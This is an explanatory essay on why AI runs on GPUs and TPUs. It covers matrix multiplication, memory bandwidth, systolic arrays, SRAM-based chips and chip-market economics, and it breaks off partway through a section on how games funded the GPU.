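# What decides which chips AI runs on, and how the choice shapes AI progress

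## What AI chips do, and what it means to choose one

Modern artificial intelligence runs on a small number of chip designs. Companies train and operate neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and image generators, mostly on accelerators, which are chips that do a narrow range of calculations much faster than a general-purpose processor. The most common accelerators are designed by Nvidia, an American company that built its business on graphics chips for video games. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity. Chips that Google and Amazon designed for themselves make up much of the rest. Engineers have also spent decades on designs that work quite differently, the best known of which are neuromorphic chips, which imitate the brain. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) calls neuromorphic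 chips promising but not yet ready for production with the largest models.

People disagree about whether AI settled on these chips because they do the job best or because of the games market or luck. If it was the games market or luck, a better kind of chip may be going unused, and AI may be advancing more slowly than it could.

### Why a neural network is mostly matrix multiplication

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called artificial neurons. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017), which describes Google's first AI chip, defines a neuron as a nonlinear function of a weighted sum. The neuron multiplies each input by a number called its weight, adds up the results, and applies the nonlinear function to the sum. This function can be as simple as replacing negative sums with zero.

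Take a layer of two neurons that receives the inputs 3 and 2. The first neuron has the weights 2 and 1, the second has 1 and −2. With one row of weights for each neuron, the layer's work is the product of a matrix and a vector:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & -2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2\cdot 3 + 1\cdot 2 \\ 1\cdot 3 - 2\cdot 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 8 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

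The layer replaces −1 with zero and passes 8 and 0 to the next layer. Computing these two outputs took four multiplications. A layer with 8,000 inputs and 8,000 outputs, a realistic size for a language model, needs 64 million. No multiplication depends on the result of another, so a chip with enough multipliers can do many of them at once.

Suppose a second pair of inputs, 4 and 1, arrives at the same layer. It becomes a second column:

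$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & -2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 4 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 8 & 9 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The arithmetic has doubled, but the chip has to fetch the same four weights from memory only once, and much of chip design depends on this.

Other kinds of layers also rely on matrix multiplication. Engineers can rewrite the convolutions of image-recognition networks as matrix products, as *WWW* (2023) explains, and the transformer, the design behind today's language models, consists largely of such products. *Data Movement Is All You Need* (Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues, 2020) measured one layer of BERT, an early transformer, during training. Matrix multiplication accounted for 99.8% of the arithmetic but only 61% of the running time, and the rest of the time went to steps that calculate little and move a lot of data. A chip with infinitely fast matrix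 multiplication and no other improvement would therefore have trained that layer only about 2.6 times faster. Matrix multiplication can take a larger share of the time when a trained model is in use. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model from Meta, *FIGFLEX* (2026) puts multiplication by the weight matrices alone at 71–85% of the time a GPU spends on a request.

### What training and inference require

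Training sets a network's weights. The network computes an output from an example, back-propagation calculates how each weight contributed to the output's error, and the training program adjusts the weights. Inference runs the trained network, so it needs only the first of these steps.

Inference can use less precise numbers than training. Jouppi and colleagues reported that 8-bit integers were usually good enough for inference, while virtually all training at the time used floating point. They also reported that multiplying 8-bit integers took a sixth of the energy and chip area of multiplying 16-bit floating-point numbers. The gap in precision between training and inference has since narrowed, and according to Epoch AI, the major AI laboratories now train with 8-bit formats too.

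Memory is the bigger difference. Engineers compare workloads by their arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* (2025), derives it for a layer with *D* inputs and *F* outputs that processes *B* tokens (words or pieces of words) together. The layer performs about 2*BDF* operations, counting each multiplication and each addition. At two bytes per number, it moves 2(*BD* + *DF* + *BF*) bytes. Hence

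$$\text{arithmetic intensity} = \frac{BDF}{BD + DF + BF} \approx B \quad \text{when } B \text{ is much smaller than } D \text{ and } F.$$

The chip does roughly as many operations per byte it reads as there are tokens in the batch. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can do about 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. If the batch has fewer than about 300 tokens, some of the chip's multipliers sit idle.

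Training clears this bar easily, because the program can feed in thousands of tokens at once. A language model answering a question clears it in only one of two phases. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) divides the work into prefill, in which the model processes the whole prompt in parallel much as in training, and decode, in which it produces its answer one token at a time. During decode for a single user, *B* is 1, and an H100 reaches about a three-hundredth of its rated speed. In an example from *How to Think About TPUs*, another chapter of the DeepMind textbook, a model with 200 billion parameters, spread over 32 of Google's chips, needs about 10 milliseconds per token just to read its weights, however fast the multipliers are.

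Serving many users together raises *B*, which helps with the weights but not with the key-value cache, the stored record of a conversation so far. Every conversation has its own cache, and the chip must reread it for each new token. Training therefore needs fast arithmetic and fast links between chips, while decode needs memory bandwidth, which has grown much more slowly than arithmetic speed. Ma and Patterson note that between 2012 and 2022 the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold and their memory bandwidth 17-fold. For years chipmakers used scaled-down versions of training systems for inference. In April 2026 Google announced a separate chip for each job, the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference, although Vahdat writes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that both can run either kind of work.

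### Four kinds of chip

A hardware paradigm is a family of chips that share one basic way of computing. Four of them matter to the dispute.

The central processing unit (CPU) is the main general-purpose chip in every ordinary computer. It can run a word processor or a bank's transactions equally well. Google Cloud's *TPU architecture* explains that this flexibility slows the CPU down, because it has to load values from memory and store the result back for every calculation, and memory is slow compared with arithmetic.

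A graphics processing unit (GPU) contains thousands of simple arithmetic units that work in parallel. Nvidia and its competitors developed it to draw images, which requires repeating the same calculation for every point on the screen. Google Cloud estimates that a GPU does about ten times as much work as a CPU in the same time on a typical training job. Today's GPUs are also partly specialized for matrix calculations. In the H100, dedicated matrix units supply 990 trillion operations per second, while the ordinary cores supply 66 trillion, according to *How to Think About GPUs*.

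The tensor processing unit (TPU) is Google's own accelerator for neural networks. Its core is a grid of multipliers, 256 by 256 in the first version, each wired to its neighbours. The weights stay in the grid and the inputs flow through it. In the example above, one cell multiplies the input 3 by the weight 2 and passes the result, 6, to the next cell, which multiplies the input 2 by the weight 1 and adds the product to get 8. Nothing goes back to memory between these steps. Jouppi and colleagues found the first TPU 15 to 30 times faster at inference than the Intel CPU and Nvidia GPU in Google's data centres at the time. Google was measuring its own chip, and it left out Nvidia's newer Maxwell GPUs because they lacked the memory protection its servers required, but the margin is large.

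A neuromorphic chip keeps memory next to its computing units, which work only when signals arrive. The units send one another occasional pulses, called spikes, and a network that works this way is called a spiking network. Examples of these chips include IBM's TrueNorth and Intel's Loihi 2. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) notes that Loihi 2 can adjust its connections on the chip as it runs, while TrueNorth cannot learn on the chip. Neuromorphic chips are attractive because they can save energy. Patel and Singh cite figures from an older generation of chips, in which fetching 64 bits from external memory uses 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, against a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation. But the savings from working only when signals arrive depend on most units being silent most of the time. A TPU's grid works best when every multiplier is busy, so the two designs suit different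 kinds of network.

### Who makes the choice

Several kinds of company are involved in making AI chips and putting them to use. Designers such as Nvidia own no factories, so a foundry, usually TSMC in Taiwan, manufactures their chips. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory dies that sit next to the processor. Patel and Singh cite the International Energy Agency's finding that this memory ran short in 2025 and will probably stay short until at least the end of 2027, so a designer with an excellent chip may still be unable to deliver it. Large cloud companies buy most of the finished chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that they own most of the world's AI computing power. AI developers often rent computing power. OpenAI, for example, reportedly gets most of its computing power through long cloud contracts, according to Epoch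 AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

Some companies fill several of these roles. Google works with Broadcom to design TPUs, installs them in its own data centres, rents them out, and trains its Gemini models on them. A custom chip is an accelerator, like the TPU, that a large buyer of computing designs for itself.

Saying that the AI industry "chose" the GPU therefore conflates three decisions: which designs companies build, which chips customers buy, and which designs stay in use.

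Designers and their investors decide early whether to build a chip. Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, writes that hardware takes much longer to develop than software, and that Google anticipated the demand behind its 2026 chips several years in advance. Buyers choose later, from fewer options, when they know actual prices and delivery dates. Whether a kind of chip persists depends on the separate choices thousands of programmers and purchasing departments make when the next generation comes out, and their existing software influences each choice.

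Success at one stage does not guarantee success at the next. About a decade ago the start-ups Cerebras and Groq built chips that relied entirely on fast on-chip memory. Ma and Patterson write that language models soon outgrew this memory, and both companies had to add external memory. In 2013 Google chose chips for the two stages separately, starting a crash project to build a chip for inference and buying off-the-shelf GPUs for training.

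### Two directions of influence

Why people choose certain hardware is a separate question from how that hardware then affects which research ideas succeed, but evidence about one is often used in arguments about the other.

Models can influence chip design. Vahdat reports, for example, that Google sized the TPU 8i's on-chip memory to fit the key-value caches of reasoning models. Chips can also influence model design. Transformers look back over earlier text through several parallel "heads", and in the original design each head stored its own data in the cache. Patel and Singh calculate that at a length of 128,000 tokens, the cache of Meta's Llama 2 7B would fill 68.7 gigabytes, five times the space of the model's weights. In the slightly larger Llama 3 8B, groups of heads share their stored data, and the cache takes 17.2 gigabytes. Researchers accepted a small loss of quality for that saving,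 and sharing became the default in several model families. Patel and Singh call the whole sequence of such changes "a hardware-driven trajectory". The computer scientist Sara Hooker's term "hardware lottery" describes a more worrying version, in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better.

Chips and models influence each other, so the good fit between transformers and GPUs doesn't by itself show which was adapted to the other. We would expect the same fit whether engineers had designed the chips to suit the models or researchers had dropped every idea that ran badly on the chips.

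### When does a factor "decide"?

A factor decides an outcome if the outcome would have changed if only that factor had been different. A factor can be present, and even help, without meeting this test.

Jouppi and colleagues recount that Google discussed using GPUs, custom chips and reconfigurable chips in its data centres as early as 2006, but concluded that the few suitable applications could run virtually free on spare capacity. Then, in 2013, a projection showed that Google would have to double its data centres if people used voice search for three minutes a day. Google's first TPU was in service 15 months after the project began. Without that projection, Google would probably have kept using its spare capacity for a while, so there is a strong case that expected demand decided when the TPU appeared. The case that it decided the chip's design is much weaker, because almost any chip for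 that workload would have needed a great many multipliers. The timing also depended on neural networks having become far better at recognising speech since 2006, since Google would not have projected such high demand otherwise.

The test gives different answers for different comparisons. The reason AI uses GPUs rather than CPUs may have nothing to do with why it uses Nvidia's GPUs rather than those of its rival AMD, or why neuromorphic chips stayed in the laboratory. The test also fails when either of two causes would have been enough on its own. If GPUs would have won on engineering alone or on the strength of the games market alone, then removing just one of these causes changes nothing, and a careless user of the test would conclude that neither mattered. Imagining both causes gone avoids this mistake.

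Five answers to the question of what decides have serious support:

- Technical practicality decides, because developers end up with whichever chips run neural networks fastest and most cheaply.
- Markets decide, because the sales of chips for other purposes, above all games, paid for the hardware that AI later took over.
- Chip companies decide, because their investments in hardware and software determine what everyone else is able to buy and use.
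- Researchers decide, because the methods and tools they adopt set the requirements that chip designers then try to meet.
- Accident and lock-in decide, because a partly lucky early lead grew as each new user made the same chips more attractive to the next and harder to leave.

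## The view that technical practicality decides

According to this view, AI runs on GPUs and TPUs because physics and the arithmetic of neural networks left few other designs worth building. The main argument is that moving data takes far more time and energy than calculating with it.

### The energy cost of moving data

In 2014 Mark Horowitz, an electrical engineer at Stanford, presented estimates of how much energy each basic operation on a chip uses. The estimates are for a 45-nanometre manufacturing process that was already several years old, but chip designers still cite them. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) restates most of the figures, and Jouppi (2025), in *Architectures for the AI Era*, quotes the one for 8-bit integers.

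| Step | Energy (picojoules) |
|---|---|
| Adding two 8-bit integers | 0.03 |
| One floating-point operation | 0.4–3.7 |
| Reading from a cache on the chip | 10–100 |
| Reading 64 bits from external memory | 1,300–2,600 |

On these figures, accessing external memory uses 325 to 650 times as much energy as even an energy-intensive arithmetic operation. Memory and arithmetic have both improved since then, and *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* still puts the ratio at 190 to 366 for newer kinds of memory. *RPU* (2026) cites 3.44 picojoules per bit, or about 220 for 64 bits, for HBM3e, a recent version of the stacked high-bandwidth memory in AI chips.

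A rough calculation shows how much this limits a chip designer. The H100 draws up to 700 watts. If all of that power went into reading memory at 3.44 picojoules per bit, the chip would receive about 25 terabytes per second, or 13 trillion 16-bit numbers. Its matrix units can do 990 trillion operations per second, so each number would have to be used in nearly 80 operations to keep them busy, even if the operations themselves used no power.

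Until about 2004, designers could lower the voltage whenever they shrank the transistors, so a chip of a given size drew roughly the same power however many transistors it held. Jouppi, the senior architect of the first TPU, points out that power density now rises as transistors shrink. More transistors no longer help much unless the design also uses less energy per operation.

Instructions use energy too. A processor has to fetch each instruction, decode it and collect the numbers it applies to. Nvidia's *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023) puts this overhead at 30 picojoules, again for a 45-nanometre process, which is twenty times the 1.5 picojoules used by a single 16-bit multiplication and addition. The overhead is a serious problem for CPUs, which get their flexibility from handling many small instructions. If one instruction instead starts a small matrix multiplication, the arithmetic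 uses at least 110 picojoules and the overhead is still 30.

### Which calculations reuse their data

A chip can avoid most of these costs if its program uses each number many times after fetching it. Matrix multiplication allows this to an unusual degree. Multiplying two matrices with *n* rows and *n* columns produces *n*² results, each of which takes *n* multiplications and about as many additions, so the total is 2*n*³ operations. The chip reads two matrices and writes one, which makes 3*n*² numbers. Hence

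$$\frac{\text{operations}}{\text{numbers moved}} = \frac{2n^3}{3n^2} = \frac{2n}{3}.$$

When a chip multiplies two matrices, doubling their dimensions doubles the operations it performs per number. Decode for a single user doesn't get this benefit, because it multiplies each matrix by a single vector and uses each entry only once. The chip performs about two operations per number, or one per byte if each number takes two bytes, however large the matrix is.

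What these ratios mean for speed depends on the chip. In the roofline model, which Patel and Singh use throughout their survey, a chip can go no faster than the lower of two limits:

$$\text{speed} \le \min(\text{peak arithmetic speed},\ \text{memory bandwidth} \times \text{arithmetic intensity}).$$

Nvidia rates its current Rubin GPU at 17.5 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second and its memory at 19.2 terabytes per second, so the GPU needs to do about 910 operations per byte moved to reach its rated speed. At one byte per number, multiplying two square matrices reaches that ratio once each has about 1,370 rows, and the matrices in large language models are usually several times bigger. Multiplying a matrix by a vector takes only two operations per byte, so the GPU would run at about 0.2% of its rated speed.

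Sorting a list or looking up records in a database reuses data much less than matrix multiplication does, so adding arithmetic hardware would not speed up these tasks much. Engineers who want the most arithmetic from a fixed supply of power therefore have a strong reason to design chips for large matrices, as do researchers who want to use that arithmetic to express their methods as operations on large matrices.

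### The systolic array and the first TPU

The grid of multipliers in a TPU is called a systolic array because data moves through it in regular pulses, like blood pumped by a heart. It is designed to use each number as many times as possible between memory accesses. The two-neuron layer from the previous section needs a grid of four cells, each holding one weight. Inputs travel from one neuron's cells to the next neuron's, and partial sums travel along the cells of a single neuron. Suppose the layer processes the inputs 3 and 2, then 4 and 1.

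| Clock tick | Neuron 1, weight 2 | Neuron 1, weight 1 | Neuron 2, weight 1 | Neuron 2, weight −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 2 = 6 | | | |
| 2 | 4 × 2 = 8 | 6 + 2 × 1 = **8** | 3 × 1 = 3 | |
| 3 | | 8 + 1 × 1 = **9** | 4 × 1 = 4 | 3 + 2 × (−2) = **−1** |
| 4 | | | | 4 + 1 × (−2) = **2** |

The bold numbers are the final results and match the matrix product. The chip read each input from its buffer once and used it twice. In a grid 256 cells wide, it would use each input 256 times. The cells need no instructions of their own, and the wires between them are short because each cell touches its neighbours. Jouppi estimates that the TPU's grid reuses data more than a hundred times and cuts the energy overhead of each calculation by more than a factor of ten. Researchers had proposed systolic arrays in the 1970s, but mainstream chip designers had largely forgotten them.

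The rated speed of the first TPU follows directly from the size of its grid. Every cell can do one multiplication and one addition per tick, and the clock ran at 700 million ticks per second:

$$256 \times 256 \times 2 \times 700{,}000{,}000 \approx 92 \text{ trillion operations per second}.$$

Half of the cells in the small example sit idle because the grid has to fill up and drain. A long stream of inputs makes this waste negligible, but the chip also has to load new weights. The first TPU's memory delivered 34 gigabytes per second, so loading the next 65,536 weights took about 1.9 microseconds. The grid could process about 1,350 inputs in that time, and it sat idle if a program supplied fewer inputs for each set of weights. Jouppi and colleagues found that this happened with four of Google's six main neural networks, which used batches of 64 to 200 inputs and reached between 2.8 and 12.3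 trillion operations per second. One convolutional network, which reuses the same weights at many positions of its input, reached 86 trillion.

Even so, Google reported that the TPU ran 15 to 30 times faster than the CPU and GPU of its day and performed 30 to 80 times as many operations per watt. Both figures are averages over very different programs. One network ran 60 times faster on the TPU than on the GPU, while another ran no faster.

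The energy figures somewhat overstate the TPU's advantage, though correcting them still leaves the CPU far behind. They leave out the power used by the server that houses the chip. With that included, the TPU's performance per watt was 17 to 34 times the CPU's and 14 to 16 times the GPU's. Most of the CPU's programs also used floating-point numbers. When Google rewrote one of them for 8-bit integers, it ran about 3.5 times faster. A similar gain on the others would have cut the TPU's advantage over the CPU, excluding the server's power, from 41–83 times to 12–24 times. Part of the TPU's gain also came from a deadline. One program had to answer within 7 milliseconds, which limited the GPU to small batches and 37% of the throughput it could otherwise have reached, while the TPU reached 80% of its own maximum.

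The same team also modelled TPUs they had not built. Quadrupling the memory bandwidth would have made the chip about three times faster on average. Quadrupling the clock speed would have barely helped the networks limited by memory bandwidth, and enlarging the grid to 512 by 512 would have made performance slightly worse, because many of Google's matrices would have fitted it poorly. The team had started with reconfigurable chips, whose circuits engineers can rewire after manufacture, but dropped them because they were slower than the GPUs then on sale. On this evidence, the designers had a fairly narrow range of good choices for this workload.

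### How GPUs and TPUs became alike

If practicality dictates the design, companies that start from different designs should end up with similar chips, as Nvidia and Google largely have.

The GPU that Google tested in 2015 had no matrix units. Nvidia introduced them in 2017 as Tensor Cores, and says a Rubin GPU has 896. Google moved towards general-purpose design. Its second TPU had to train networks as well as run them. Jouppi recounts that the team started from a conventional vector processor, which compilers already handled well, and added the matrix grid to it. The team also gave the chip a 16-bit number format that covers the same range as 32-bit numbers with less precision. Nvidia's GPUs now support this format too.

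The specifications of the two companies' current chips show how far this has gone (Nvidia; Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026, *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*).

| | Nvidia Rubin | Google TPU 8t (training) | Google TPU 8i (inference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 4-bit speed (quadrillion operations per second) | 35 | 12.6 | 10.1 |
| Stacked memory (gigabytes) | 288 | 216 | 288 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 19.2 | 6.5 | 8.6 |
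| Operations per byte | about 1,820 | about 1,930 | about 1,170 |

Rubin is nearly three times as fast as the TPU 8t, but the two chips have almost the same balance between arithmetic and memory. Nvidia and Google have also run into the same secondary bottleneck. Softmax, the step that turns a transformer's attention scores into proportions, needs exponentials, which the matrix units can't compute. Nvidia made each Rubin core four times as fast at 16-bit exponentials as a core in the original version of the previous generation. Gupta and Mugazambi describe how a rebalanced vector unit in the TPU 8t lets softmax run while the matrix unit does other work.

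Prices also suggest that the pressure is real. Ma and Patterson report that stacked memory became 1.35 times more expensive between 2023 and 2025, both per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth, while ordinary memory had been getting cheaper. Chip designers still used more and more stacked memory. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs went from four stacks in the Volta generation to eight in Blackwell and Rubin. Companies would be unlikely to do this if a cheap substitute with enough bandwidth existed.

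The chips still differ in how they connect to one another. Nvidia joins 72 GPUs in a rack through switches, while Google wires up to 9,600 of its training chips into a three-dimensional grid. The similarities are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the two companies don't design their chips independently. They read each other's papers, so some of the convergence must be imitation. They also buy memory from the same few suppliers and sell computing power to people who run much the same models.

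### Keeping the model on the chip

A designer can also address the memory problem by storing the model's weights on the chip itself, in memory called SRAM. SRAM sits beside the arithmetic units and is much faster to read than external memory, but each bit takes up far more silicon. Groq stored weights this way on chips of ordinary size, and Cerebras on a single processor made from an entire silicon wafer. *The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared both with GPUs and other accelerators.

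| | Nvidia H100 | Cerebras CS-3 | Groq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory for weights (gigabytes) | 80 | 44 | 0.23 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 3.35 | 21,000 | 80 |
| Rated speed (trillion operations per second) | 1,979 | 125,000 | 188 |
| Operations per byte | about 590 | about 6 | about 2.4 |

The speed ratings are not strictly comparable, but the differences in the bottom row are too large for this to matter. Producing an answer for one user takes roughly one or two operations per byte, and the two SRAM designs come close to that ratio. When Golden and colleagues ran a small language model for few users at a time, Cerebras took 23% as long per token as the H100, and Groq took 30%. Better software could not account for the gap, because switching off the H100's software optimizations slowed it by at most a factor of 2.14, while Cerebras was more than four times as fast as the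 optimized H100.

The designs that reach this speed have less memory capacity. At one byte per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters needs more than 300 Groq chips just to hold its weights. Golden and colleagues calculate that hosting such a model takes between 2 and 576 accelerators, depending on the design, and the chips have to exchange data at every step. In their model of a long-context workload, Groq is among the best choices for generating tokens only if this communication takes no time. Communication slows Cerebras less because so much of the traffic stays on the wafer, but Cerebras loses its lead over GPUs and TPUs as the number of simultaneous users grows. It also draws 80% of its rated power while idle, compared with 20% for the GPUs, so an owner needs to keep it busy.

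SRAM designs therefore work best for giving fast answers to a few users, but large cloud companies have usually cared more about serving many users cheaply. Mainstream chip companies have since borrowed from these designs. The TPU 8i has three times as much SRAM as its predecessor, and Nvidia now sells racks of Groq chips to work alongside Rubin. This is consistent with the practicality view, since a change in what customers want should change which chip is practical.

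Putting the arithmetic inside the memory chips would be more radical. In one comparison in *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation*, a conventional server uses 3,010 picojoules per operation, 3,000 of them to move data, while processing inside memory uses 170. Ma and Patterson, both Google engineers, nonetheless advise against it for language models in data centres. Programmers would have to cut a model into pieces of 32 to 64 megabytes that rarely exchange data, which in their experience is too hard. They prefer to put processors on separate dies right next to the memory, which saves less energy but allows pieces about a thousand times larger.

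That is a good practical reason, but it doesn't come from physics alone. If "practical" includes what programmers can manage with the tools they have, then what is practical depends partly on who has paid for the tools.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

The energy figures explain why chips can do matrix multiplication efficiently, but not why artificial intelligence should consist of it. The best-known argument that could explain this comes from Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. In his short 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he argued that general methods which benefit from more computation have repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge of a subject. Chess programs that searched enormous numbers of positions overtook programs full of expert strategy, and much the same later happened in Go, speech recognition and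 computer vision. Sutton thought researchers kept being surprised because they planned as if their supply of computation were fixed, when its price was falling exponentially.

Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind apply this lesson to hardware in a post for SIGARCH, a professional society for computer architects. If the methods that scale best with computation always win, then deep learning won fairly, because it produced better results when researchers gave it more hardware. By the same reasoning, a single dominant kind of chip speeds up the whole field, because everyone benefits from each improvement to it. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg present this position mainly to question it, but it is a serious one, and together with the energy figures it makes the practicality view much stronger. The winning methods are those that can use the most computation. Methods that reuse their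 data get the most computation out of a given power supply, and few kinds of calculation reuse data as heavily as matrix multiplication.

The argument's weak point is the word "computation", which covers both arithmetic and memory bandwidth. The price of arithmetic fell much faster, so a method that accesses scattered parts of a large memory benefited far less than one built on dense matrices. In practice, Sutton's lesson favours methods that suit the chips companies actually made.

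A better algorithm can also speed up a program as much as decades of hardware improvements. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg estimate that hardware gains from the 1980s to 2020 were about 30,000-fold, and they credit the k-d tree with a similar speed-up on its own problem. A k-d tree arranges data so that a program can find the nearest match without checking every item. It saves time by skipping calculations, whereas a grid of multipliers is designed to keep calculating.

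### Were the algorithms chosen to suit the chips?

The main objection to the practicality view is that engineers compare chips on the algorithms people already use, and people use those algorithms partly because they run well on existing chips. In Google's own account of the TPU 8i, for example, Vahdat writes that the company designed the chip's network specifically for the communication needs of today's most capable reasoning models. An unusual chip that loses to the TPU 8i on those models has lost on work that the TPU 8i's network was designed for.

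The handling of zeros is a more concrete example. Multiplying by zero is wasted work, and many networks produce a lot of zeros. Jouppi and colleagues cite a 2016 design in which 44% of the inputs to the multiplications were zero, and skipping them made the chip 1.4 times faster on average. The first TPU could not skip them, because Google had left the feature out to save time. A researcher whose method produced mostly zeros would have seen no benefit on that chip and might reasonably have dropped the idea. Later chips can skip zeros, but mainly in a regular pattern where two of every four values are zero. Patel and Singh note that irregular patterns could in theory save more, but that general-purpose hardware exploits them poorly.

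The best reply is based on machines that engineers built before anyone could have adapted neural networks to GPUs. Jouppi and colleagues describe several. The CNAPS chip of 1990 had an array of 64 low-precision multipliers. Synapse-1, from about the same time, used a systolic chip that did sixteen 16-bit multiplications at once. In 1995 a speech recognition group began using SPERT-II, whose custom chip took 8-bit and 16-bit inputs and ran neural networks 25 times faster than a workstation of the period. Its designers found that 16 bits were too few for training and that using two 16-bit words for each number doubled the training time. They made up the lost time by processing examples in batches of 32 to 1,000.

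Low precision, rows or grids of multipliers, and batches are central to today's accelerators. The teams behind these earlier machines arrived at them two decades before the first TPU, when graphics chips could not run neural networks, so it is hard to attribute these choices to the influence of GPUs.

But all of these teams assumed that a neural network computes weighted sums. Their agreement is good evidence that anyone who wants to run such networks will end up with something like a matrix multiplier, but much weaker evidence that the best possible AI would use such networks. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so at least one quite different arrangement is evidently physically possible, whether or not engineers can copy it. The practicality view is therefore well supported only if we take the familiar kind of neural network as given.

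Technical practicality also leaves much undecided among chips that multiply matrices well. It rules out the CPU, since the one in Google's comparison could do 2.6 trillion 8-bit operations per second against the TPU's 92 trillion, but it doesn't decide between the GPU and the TPU. Golden and colleagues found that the best platform changed with the size of the model, the length of the text and the number of simultaneous users, and Patel and Singh conclude that no design is best for everything. Yet GPUs bring in roughly 80% of all revenue from AI accelerators, according to an estimate that Patel and Singh cite. Physics can't easily explain such a large lead when the designs have grown so similar.

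The machines of the 1990s were soundly engineered, but none became a standard. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg observe that many special-purpose computers were brilliant ideas that failed because their markets were small, while chips with mass markets kept getting cheaper and faster.

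## The view that markets decide: games, cryptocurrency and chip volumes

Designing a chip costs tens of millions of dollars, whether the company goes on to sell a thousand or ten million. A company that sells a chip in large numbers can therefore price it low and still fund the design of the next one. According to the markets view, AI runs on GPUs because sales to video game players had already covered the cost of developing them, and AI researchers could not have funded anything comparable themselves.

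### How many chips a special design has to sell

In *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, Thompson and Spanuth (2018) worked out when it is worth building a specialized chip instead of relying on CPUs. The specialized chip is faster from the start, but it costs more, and CPUs keep improving.

They first compare prices. Either kind of chip costs about $50 to manufacture. A CPU also has a fixed cost of roughly $50 per chip, which they estimate from Intel's accounts. The specialized chip has a fixed cost of about $30 million, spread over the *N* chips its maker sells. If both makers add the same percentage for profit, the specialized chip's price is (50 + 30,000,000/*N*)/100 times the CPU's.

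A buyer who replaces a CPU every four years could spend the price of one specialized chip on a series of CPUs instead, each better than the last. The series would last *T* years, where

$$T = 4 \times \frac{50 + 30{,}000{,}000/N}{100} = 2\left(1 + \frac{600{,}000}{N}\right).$$

If CPUs improve by a fraction λ each year, their speed grows at the continuous rate *r* = ln(1 + λ). The specialized chip wins if its initial speed-up *S* over today's CPU is at least as large as the average speed of the whole series:

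$$S \ge \frac{e^{rT} - 1}{rT}.$$

A specialized chip that sells 83,000 units carries about $361 of fixed cost per unit, so it costs 4.1 times as much as a CPU, and *T* is about 16.5 years. If CPUs improve by 48% a year, in less than 12 years they overtake a chip that started out 100 times faster, and after 16.5 years they are more than 600 times faster than today's. Their average speed over the 16.5 years is close to 100 times today's, so a specialized chip that is 100 times faster than today's CPUs just breaks even.

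Thompson and Spanuth took the 48% from US government price statistics for 2000 to 2004. By 2008 to 2013 the improvement had slowed to 8% a year, which made specialization much easier to justify.

| Speed-up over a CPU | Break-even volume, CPUs improving 48% a year | Break-even volume, CPUs improving 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 10 times | 167,000 | 27,000 |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

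These break-even volumes rise in proportion to the fixed cost. A chip made with the leading manufacturing technology of 2018 cost about $80 million to develop, which multiplies every volume by 2.7. Rewriting software for a new chip also adds to the fixed cost. Thompson and Spanuth assume $11 per line, so rewriting a program of 100,000 lines costs about $1 million. Rewriting Microsoft Office, with some 45 million lines, would cost about $500 million and raise the break-even volume almost eighteenfold.

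At low volumes, the model makes an unrealistic comparison. A specialized chip that sells 15,000 units costs as much as 20 CPUs, so the model compares it with a series of CPUs lasting 82 years, which is further ahead than anyone plans. Someone training a neural network would probably buy the 20 CPUs at once, because the work divides easily among processors. The specialized chip is then the better purchase if its speed-up exceeds the ratio of its price to a CPU's, and the break-even volumes become about 3,000, 32,000 and 200,000 for speed-ups of 100, 10 and 2. These volumes do not depend on how fast CPUs improve, provided the buyer replaces both kinds of chip on the same schedule. The slowdown in CPU improvement may therefore have mattered less than it appears from the table. But a designer who can sell only a few thousand chips needs a speed-up of about a hundredfold even on this more favourable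 calculation.

How fast chips improve also depends on sales. Thompson and Spanuth describe a cycle in which early buyers finance a better chip, which attracts more buyers, who finance the next one. This cycle funded the $183 billion Intel spent on research and factories over a decade. Anyone designing a specialized chip in the 1990s had to compete with improvements funded by everyone who bought a PC.

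Electric motors never went through such a cycle. In the 1910s the Hamilton Beach company sold a universal home motor for $11.50, which could power a sewing machine or other household appliances. Motors did not improve fast enough for one model to serve every purpose, so manufacturers built a different motor into each appliance. Thompson and Spanuth expect computing to split up in the same way as CPU improvement slows. They predict that work with a large market will move to fast specialized chips, and everything else will remain on CPUs that barely improve.

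### Games paid for the GPU

The GPU was a specialized chip with a mass market. Almost every computer needed one to draw images, and gamers kept buying faster ones. A researcher who wanted to run a neural network on a GPU could buy one in a shop and pay only a tiny share of its design cost.

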